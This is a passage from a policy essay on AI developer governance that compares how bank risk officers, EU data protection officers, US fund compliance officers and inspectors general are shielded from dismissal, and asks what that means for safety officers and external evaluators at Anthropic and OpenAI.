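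SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, has close social ties to AI companies, and holds no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responds to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks, arguing that bank supervisors are effective because they are backed by serious government penalties.

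Both critics are right about authority, because a company that can end its evaluators' access has much the same power over them as a chief executive has over a safety officer. But publication still has some value. If Amodei replaced Kaplan as RSO to get a Risk Report approved, METR's team might well hear about it, and the redaction categories made public so far don't obviously cover it. Anthropic could end the arrangement first, but the sudden departure of six evaluators would be hard to explain. METR also showed some willingness to disagree with Anthropic when it reviewed the company's August report.

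### Who should appoint and withdraw them

In June, Anthropic (2026) suggested in a policy document called the Advanced AI Framework that developers engage at least one qualified evaluator with no financial interest in the developer. To discourage companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator, the government could license and rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random in high-stakes cases. A common industry fund could pay the evaluators.

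Random assignment would stop the company from choosing its evaluator, and pooled funding would stop it from threatening not to renew the evaluator's contract. Under one option in the proposal, an agency could also penalize a developer, or bar it from deploying more models, if the evaluator hadn't had enough time or access to do the job. A chief executive who dismissed the evaluators during a dispute over a release would then risk delaying that release.

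The same document does less for safety officers. It would require a developer's framework to identify the corporate officer "primarily accountable" for carrying it out. This would improve on Google DeepMind's framework, and outsiders could notice when the officer changed. But the proposal doesn't cover who appoints or can remove that officer. Without such rules, the officer could be blamed for a bad release and still be dismissed for opposing one. The proposed ban on retaliation would cover contractors, unlike SB 53's rule, but it would again protect reports and not refusals.

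If a government agency chooses the evaluators, an administration hostile to regulation could pick weak ones or withdraw good ones, and one with a grudge against a company could pick unfairly harsh ones. The best arrangement is probably for an agency to assign evaluators from a licensed pool for a fixed period and let the company object to a particular person for a stated reason. The agency should also have to publish its reasons for withdrawing anyone early.

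Congress might not pass AI regulation soon. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but a Columbia professor quoted by Stanton expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

A federal law could also leave safety officers worse off if it displaced SB 53 without replacing the whistleblower rule. Amodei opposes that and wants federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this passage in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and agrees.

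### Do such rules entrench large firms?

The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026) asks who would benefit most from the rules Amodei wants. It is reasonable to suspect Anthropic would, because a company with thousands of employees can absorb the cost of evaluators, lawyers and reports more easily than a new competitor can. Karpf (2026) also points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was already winning the commercial race when Amodei called for slowing it down.

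Current laws largely avoid this problem through their thresholds. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply their framework duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The EU code's drafters said on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they assumed its safety chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Anthropic's June proposal would also exempt developers with less than $500 million in AI revenue, unless they spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

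Industry was divided over SB 53, which also makes it too simple to say that incumbents wrote the bill to protect themselves. Anthropic supported it, but a California State Assembly analysis lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents. Three other business groups, including TechNet, opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it.

But thresholds don't help a challenger that has just crossed them. It might have to admit several evaluators, secure their access and pay into a fund while trying to catch up with competitors that did all this years earlier. If regulators treated Anthropic's billion-dollar partnership as the standard, few newcomers could meet it. These burdens are a good argument for pooling funding and for scaling the number of evaluators to the danger of a company's models.

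The burden of compliance is a much weaker argument against rules on appointing and removing safety officers. A developer of any size can publish who appoints its safety officer and notify its directors before replacing that officer, at almost no cost. Requiring the board's consent would slow decisions a little, mostly at companies where the chief executive is used to deciding alone.

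## Dismissal protection for risk, compliance and audit officers in other fields

Large banks in Europe and the United States need their directors' consent to remove a chief risk officer. The leading AI developers have published no such rule for their safety officers. Other fields protect similar officers differently. European companies may not dismiss a data protection officer for doing the job, the directors of American investment funds decide whether to remove a fund's compliance officer, and the US president must notify Congress before removing an inspector general.

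The evidence on dismissal protection is mixed. Some studies link strong risk officers to smaller losses in the 2008 financial crisis, but they don't isolate the effect of limiting dismissal. In two well-known disputes, the risk officer lost the post even though the directors had heard the officer's warning.

### Chief risk officers at banks

A chief risk officer estimates how much a bank could lose on its loans and trades, and challenges business that looks too risky. The job resembles an AI safety officer's because both officers have to object to things that would make money for their employer.

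The international model is the Basel Committee's *Corporate governance* (2026), a set of guidelines from bank supervisors in many countries on how banks should organize themselves. Under these guidelines, the board or its risk committee should approve the "appointment, dismissal and other changes" to the chief risk officer's position, as well as the officer's pay and budget. A bank that removes the officer should announce it publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor.

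The words "other changes" would arguably cover a reorganization like OpenAI's in July 2026, which put the safety teams under an executive who also ran research. A bank would need its directors' approval before making a similar change to its chief risk officer's position.

The guidelines also separate the chief risk officer from revenue-generating business. The officer should report directly to the board or its risk committee, be able to meet them without executives present, and hold no other senior management job. Jared Kaplan, presumably still Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), would not qualify because he is also its chief science officer.

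According to a footnote in the guidelines, a risk officer who helps approve a loan may find it awkward to criticize that loan later, so some banks let the officer veto loans but not approve them. Anthropic's RSO approves models and later has to judge in Risk Reports whether those models are dangerous. Giving the RSO only a veto might make it easier for them to admit that an earlier decision was wrong.

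EU law is firmer than the Basel guidelines, which leave each country to decide how to apply them. Under Article 76 of the Capital Requirements Directive, a bank cannot remove its head of risk without prior approval from the board "in its supervisory function", meaning the directors who oversee management. The European Banking Authority (EBA) extended this rule to the heads of compliance and internal audit in its July 2021 guidelines. It also expects significant banks to tell their supervisor promptly why they removed one of these officers.

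Limiting the decision to supervisory directors excludes the chief executive, who then could not hold a tie-breaking vote like the one Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had in October 2026.

The EBA has proposed replacing its 2021 guidelines on internal governance, according to Gleiss Lutz's *The EBA publishes draft guidelines on internal governance for consultation*. Under the EBA's *Consultation Paper on draft amended Guidelines on internal governance* (2025), one person could not be both a bank's chief executive and the chair of its supervisory board. Banks would also have to look for conflicts of interest arising from family relationships and record how they deal with any they find. If a European bank's chair were the chief executive's sister, as Anthropic's is, the bank would have to explain how she could impartially judge a dispute between the chief executive and the risk officer.

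In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, adopted "heightened standards" in 2014 for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. Under the version in force in 2023 (OCC, 2023), the board or its risk committee approves all decisions to appoint or remove a chief risk executive and sets that person's pay. The board's audit committee has the same powers over the head of internal audit.

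The American standards also call for risk staff to tell the board or its risk committee about significant cases in which their assessment "differs from the Chief Executive Officer". OpenAI has no published equivalent. A similar rule would require its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) to inform the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) whenever Sam Altman, the chief executive, rejected the SAG's advice on an important model. The SSC could then act before anyone lost their post.

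In December 2025, OCC (2025) proposed raising the threshold for these standards to $700 billion, which would reduce the number of covered banks from 38 to eight. It also asked whether to rescind the standards altogether. The agency argued that they were too prescriptive and that directors could better spend the time overseeing strategy and major risks. It estimated the paperwork at 3,776 hours per bank, but the rule on removing risk executives can account for very little of that.

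The OCC standards in force in late August still had the $50 billion threshold (OCC, 2026), and the agency's list of final rules issued by September 1 doesn't include the change (OCC, 2026).

### Data protection officers in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires many organizations to have a data protection officer, who monitors how they handle personal data. Under Article 38(3), the officer takes no instructions on how to do this, reports to the highest level of management, and may not be dismissed or penalized "for performing his tasks". The GDPR allows dismissal for other reasons and doesn't require the directors' consent.

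A rule worded like the GDPR's would help a safety officer who refused to approve a release, because refusing is one of the officer's tasks. California's SB 53 mainly helps officers who report a danger. But a company could still get around the GDPR's rule if it had a plausible alternative reason for the dismissal, such as a reorganization.

German law requires just cause to dismiss a data protection officer, even when the dismissal is unrelated to the officer's work. Leistritz, a German company, hired a head of legal affairs in January 2018 and made her its data protection officer that February. In July it dismissed her, saying it was reorganizing and would outsource both legal advice and data protection. German courts held that outsourcing did not amount to just cause. Leistritz then argued that Germany could not protect these officers more strongly than the GDPR does.

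The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in *Leistritz* (2022). Member states may require just cause to dismiss an officer, but only if the rule doesn't undermine the GDPR's aims. A country couldn't, for example, make a company keep an officer who was no longer qualified or failed to do the job properly.

In *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), a company removed its data protection officer from the post but kept him as an employee. He also chaired the works council, which represents employees, and the regional data protection authority had asked for his removal because it thought the two roles were incompatible. The Court of Justice held that an officer has a conflict of interest if another role involves deciding why and how the company processes personal data. Germany's Federal Labor Court then upheld the removal.

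This suggests how just cause might work for AI safety officers. A developer could remove an officer who took charge of a product team, since that person would be judging their own work, but wanting to combine two departments would not be reason enough. Of the protections described here, Germany's would do most to stop a company from using a reorganization as a pretext for removing the officer.

### Compliance officers at US investment funds

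The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 38a-1 in December 2003, soon after a scandal over trading abuses at mutual funds. A mutual fund usually has a board of directors but few or no employees, because a separate management company runs it. The fund's compliance officer often works for that company and has to check its conduct.

Under the rule, only the fund's board can remove the compliance officer from the post, and a majority of its independent directors must agree. The board and a majority of its independent directors must also approve the officer's appointment and pay. At least once a year, the officer gives the board a written report and meets the independent directors separately. The rule also forbids staff of the fund and the management company from coercing or misleading the officer.

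OpenAI's structure is similar, since its safety staff work for the company and the SSC belongs to the nonprofit. If a rule like 38a-1 applied, Altman could not replace the head of safety without the SSC's agreement. The required private meetings would also give the SSC information that management had not selected.

The rule protects the compliance officer's current post better than their career prospects. The management company may still influence promotions and future jobs, so an officer who hopes to stay there for twenty years has reason to keep its executives happy. The SEC partly deals with this by having the directors approve the officer's pay.

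### US inspectors general

Inspectors general investigate waste, fraud and misconduct inside federal agencies. At the largest agencies, the president appoints them with the Senate's consent. The president can also remove them, but must first give both houses of Congress 30 days' notice and explain the reasons, so that Congress has time to object.

The notice requirement did little to protect Michael Atkinson, the intelligence agencies' inspector general, who had told Congress about the whistleblower complaint that led to President Trump's first impeachment. In April 2020 Trump notified Congress that he was removing Atkinson because he no longer had full confidence in him. Trump put him on leave immediately, so Atkinson spent the notice period out of office. In 2022 Congress began to require "detailed and case-specific reasons" for removals and restricted the use of leave during the 30-day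 notice period.

In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general at once without giving Congress the required notice. They received short emails that cited changing priorities. Eight of them sued. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had broken the law but declined to reinstate them because he could give notice and remove them again 30 days later.

The inspectors general proved their case but remained out of office. A notice rule gives other people time to act, so it offers little protection if they don't. Two senior senators, one from each party, wrote to Trump asking for the missing reasons, but Congress did not get the inspectors general reinstated.

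Notice would be more useful at OpenAI, where it would go to the SSC, which has the power to halt a release. Even without saving the head of safety's job, the SSC could hold the model back while it found out what the disagreement was about.

| Officer | Who decides on removal | Limit | Who else learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank chief risk officer | Management, with consent from the board or its risk committee | Consent, with no list of permitted reasons | Under Basel's guidelines, the supervisor and the public |
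| EU data protection officer | The company | Not for performing the officer's tasks; just cause in Germany | The data protection authority, through a change of contact details |
| US fund compliance officer | The fund's board, including most independent directors | Consent, with no list of permitted reasons | No one, under Rule 38a-1 itself |
| US inspector general | The president | 30 days' notice and detailed reasons | Congress |

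### Do strong risk officers make banks safer?

The study closest to the question, *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012), examined the stock returns and return on equity of 372 US banks in 2007 and 2008. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better than those whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Banks with more familiar signs of good governance, such as an independent board, did about the same as other banks or worse.

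This fits the argument for letting safety officers bypass the chief executive. But banks that were already cautious may have been more willing to give their risk officers a direct line to the board, so the reporting line may not have caused the caution. Stock returns over two very bad years also don't show whether a bank took sensible risks in ordinary times.

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) built an index of the strength of risk management at 72 US bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. A bank scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was a senior executive, was among the five best-paid people at the company, or earned a lot compared with the chief executive. It also scored higher if its risk committee met often and had experienced members. Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and were less exposed to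 extreme losses during it.

The index measures a risk officer's status rather than job security, so a well-paid officer would raise a bank's score even if the chief executive could dismiss them at any time. If these results apply to AI developers, they support giving the job to an influential co-founder like Kaplan at least as much as they support a rule on removal.

*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) studied 157 large US banks between 1995 and 2010 and found that banks increased their holdings of new, risky derivatives after appointing a chief risk officer. It suggests two explanations. Many risk officers saw their job as getting the best return for a given amount of risk, which made derivatives attractive. Traders may also have monitored their own risks less carefully once a risk officer was responsible for doing so.

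Similarly, engineers at an AI company who know the SAG will review a model might leave the difficult questions to it, and a safety officer might come to see the job as finding a way to release every model. Protecting the officer from dismissal wouldn't help with either problem. But derivatives holdings are only one measure of a bank's risk, and some banks may have appointed a risk officer because they already planned to expand their derivatives trading.

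*Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) was better able to separate cause from effect. After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required US bank holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with more than $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. The study compared banks that the law forced to change with banks that already met the requirements, and found no effect on bank risk from either requirement.

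That is the strongest evidence against expecting much from a job title alone. It doesn't show that chief risk officers are useless, because a bank that creates the post only to satisfy a law may fill it with someone who has little influence. Supervisors were also pressing every large bank to be careful in the years after the crisis, which would make differences between banks harder to detect.

None of the four studies compares officers who had dismissal protection with otherwise similar officers who didn't. That comparison would be difficult because the rules took effect at most large banks in a country at about the same time. The case for protecting safety officers therefore depends more on reasoning about incentives and on individual disputes than on statistics.

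### Paul Moore at HBOS

Paul Moore became head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, one of Britain's largest banks, in 2002. In evidence to Parliament's Treasury Committee in February 2009, he said he had told the board that the bank's sales culture was out of balance with its controls and that the bank ought to slow down. He also said the finance director had prevented this from being properly recorded in the minutes.

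James Crosby, the chief executive, dismissed Moore in late 2004 as part of a reorganization of the risk department. Jo Dawson, who came from a sales job, became group risk director. Moore said Dawson had never worked as a risk manager. Crosby denied that he had dismissed Moore for raising concerns.

The directors knew about the dispute. After Moore complained, HBOS had its auditor, KPMG, investigate his allegations, and KPMG largely supported the bank. The Financial Services Authority, which then regulated British banks, accepted the outcome. Crosby had joined the regulator's board that year, although there is no evidence that this affected its view. Moore settled his legal claim against HBOS in 2005.

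HBOS nearly collapsed in 2008 and survived through a takeover and public money. Moore was right that the bank was growing too fast, but it isn't clear that keeping him would have saved it. His department dealt mainly with how the bank sold products to the public, whereas the bank's largest losses came from lending to businesses.

The people who ran the risk department afterward may matter more. In *An accident waiting to happen* (2013), Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that successive group risk directors had been "fatally weakened" by their inexperience in risk management and by knowing their next promotion would come from elsewhere in the bank. Protecting them from dismissal would not have changed that, but requiring the board to approve a qualified successor might have.

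### Michael Roseman at MF Global

The dispute at MF Global, an American brokerage, is closer to a dispute over whether to release an AI model, because it concerned a specific plan that the chief executive badly wanted. Jon Corzine, a former New Jersey governor and head of Goldman Sachs, took over the company in 2010 and began buying the debt of troubled European governments with borrowed money.

Michael Roseman, the chief risk officer, warned that the company could run out of cash even if every government repaid its debt, because lenders might become nervous and demand more collateral before repayment. Roseman told a House subcommittee in February 2012 that he had raised this with Corzine and, in late 2010, had shown the board how much cash the company might need. Corzine thought those scenarios implausible, and the directors allowed the positions to grow.

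In January 2011, MF Global told Roseman that it was replacing him, and he left that March. His successor, Michael Stockman, reported to the chief operating officer, while Roseman had reported to Corzine and had direct access to the board. Nobody has proved that the company replaced Roseman because of his warnings. The European positions eventually exceeded $6 billion. Lenders and customers lost confidence, and the company filed for bankruptcy on October 31, 2011.

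A rule requiring the board's consent would probably not have kept either man in his job, because both boards knew of the danger, though they may have misjudged it. HBOS's directors stood by Crosby after an investigation, and MF Global's directors had already heard from Roseman and chosen Corzine's plan.

Requiring the directors' consent might still have made a small difference. MF Global's directors would have had to make a formal, recorded decision to replace the person who had just warned them. They could also have asked why the next risk officer needed to report to a lower-ranking executive, which is easier to ask before a removal than after it.

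OpenAI's directors may know less about a dispute than MF Global's did. If so, requiring the board's consent to remove an officer would help more at OpenAI than it would have at MF Global, provided the officer could first explain the disagreement to the directors.

### Schuett's proposals for AI developers

In *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks From AI* (2022), Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, adapts a model that banks already use to AI developers. The teams that build a product manage its risks, a separate group of risk and compliance staff advises and challenges them, and internal auditors check whether both are doing their jobs. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI divides responsibilities in a similar way.

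Schuett argues that adopting this model would expose gaps, because a company would have to decide who was responsible for each risk, and that it would help the board oversee management. The model is common in other industries, but that doesn't prove it works, and Schuett considers its effectiveness uncertain.

In *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett recommends a permanent team, independent of senior management, that assesses the company's risk management and reports directly to the board. The team could also receive complaints from whistleblowers. Schuett bases the design on the internal audit profession's international standards, under which the board approves the appointment and removal of the chief auditor.

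If OpenAI had an internal audit team that reported to the SSC, the team could read the SAG's recommendations, compare them with what management had told the SSC, and ask departing members why they had left. The auditors would see a pattern of objectors losing their seats long before the public did, and outside reviewers can't easily detect such a pattern.

But auditors usually examine decisions after managers have made them, so they would rarely settle an argument about an imminent release. Schuett also concedes that auditing slows a company down, costs money, and depends on having people able and willing to find fault. There is little empirical evidence for its benefits.

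AI governance specialists seem to like these ideas. Schuett and colleagues (2023) asked 51 experts for *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* whether they agreed with 50 statements about what leading developers should do, including appointing a chief risk officer and setting up an internal audit team. On average, respondents agreed with every statement. Such uniform approval suggests that the answers reflect goodwill toward safety practices in general more than they show which practices would work. It is harder to agree on who should be able to dismiss the chief risk officer.

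### What banks have that AI developers lack

If a bank removes its risk officer, the bank's supervisor can ask why, examine the bank's records and, if necessary, restrict its business. Having to announce the removal and discuss it with the supervisor probably deters more bad dismissals than the directors' vote does. SB 53 doesn't require a US AI developer that replaces its safety officer to explain the decision to any regulator. A federal licensing agency of the kind Amodei has proposed could eventually ask for an explanation.

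Supervisors do not always protect these officers either. Britain's regulator accepted HBOS's account of Moore's dismissal. In *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*, Sanneh (2026) reported that two American agencies had told examiners in August to concentrate on material financial risks. An examiner following those instructions may have less reason to ask about a risk officer's departure unless the bank is also losing money.

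The heads of supervisory agencies need protection too. The Basel Committee expects countries to have a transparent process for appointing and removing them, for much the same reason that it wants directors to decide on chief risk officers. If a politician could dismiss the head of an AI regulator at will, the regulator could lose its independence as quickly as the inspectors general did.

Banks also have more settled ways to measure risk. If a trading desk exceeds a limit that the board has approved, the risk officer can point to the number. AI developers have thresholds too, but staff often disagree about whether a model has crossed one, and the tests can miss a lot. Bank measures are less reliable than they look, as the 2008 financial crisis showed, but they give both sides of a dispute a specific figure to discuss.

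A just-cause rule requires a court or a board to decide whether an officer did the job badly, which is hard if experts can't agree on whether the model was dangerous. Requiring consent or notice avoids that problem. Directors can refuse to let the chief executive replace the officer right away, even if they haven't decided who is right about the model.

AI developers also have fewer qualified candidates to choose from than banks do. A large bank that loses its chief risk officer can recruit from dozens of other banks, and a banking supervisor can tell whether the replacement is competent. Few people understand both advanced AI models and the dangers they might pose, and most of them already work for a handful of companies. OpenAI had to hire its most recent known head of preparedness from Anthropic.

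A small pool of qualified candidates gives the officer some protection, because a dismissed officer is harder to replace. It also makes it harder to follow a rule that bars anyone with another senior job or a financial interest. A developer that applied the Basel guidelines strictly would exclude most of its own senior scientists, and might appoint a safety officer who was fully independent but couldn't tell when the research staff were wrong.

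None of these differences is a reason to let the chief executive alone decide whether to replace the safety officer. Anthropic and OpenAI could each require approval from their board's safety committee before making that change, without waiting for a regulator, a better test or a larger profession.

### What protection can cost

The most familiar objection to dismissal protection is that it keeps bad officers in their jobs. A safety officer might be slow, careless or unable to tell a serious danger from a trivial one. If the chief executive needs the board's consent to remove that person, directors who don't want to look hostile to safety may refuse for too long. Meanwhile the company could delay useful models, or release a dangerous one because the officer didn't understand it.

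Protection rules can still allow incompetent officers to be removed. The *Leistritz* judgment leaves companies free to dismiss data protection officers who lack the necessary ability, and where a dismissal needs the board's consent, the board can give it. Officers who are easy to remove aren't necessarily good, either. In 2024, a committee of inspectors general found serious misconduct by Joseph Cuffari, the inspector general for the Department of Homeland Security. Presidents could have removed him with 30 days' notice, yet he was still in office after Trump dismissed other inspectors general in January 2025. Employers tend to remove officials who cause them trouble, so they may keep incompetent ones who cause very little.

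Isolation is probably a greater danger to an AI safety officer than dismissal. Executives who can't remove the officer may stop inviting them to meetings, discuss plans by phone, or send them test results only a day before the launch. The GDPR addresses this by requiring companies to involve the data protection officer "properly and in a timely manner" in all matters concerning personal data. Without a similar right to information, a safety officer protected from dismissal could keep the job but know too little to object.

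A chief executive who expects an officer to be hard to remove will also choose more carefully, and may prefer somebody agreeable. That would defeat the purpose of protection, because an agreeable officer with a secure job is less useful than a determined one who could be dismissed. The bank and fund rules avoid this problem by giving directors a say in both appointment and removal. An AI developer that gave directors a say in only one of these might be better off starting with appointment.
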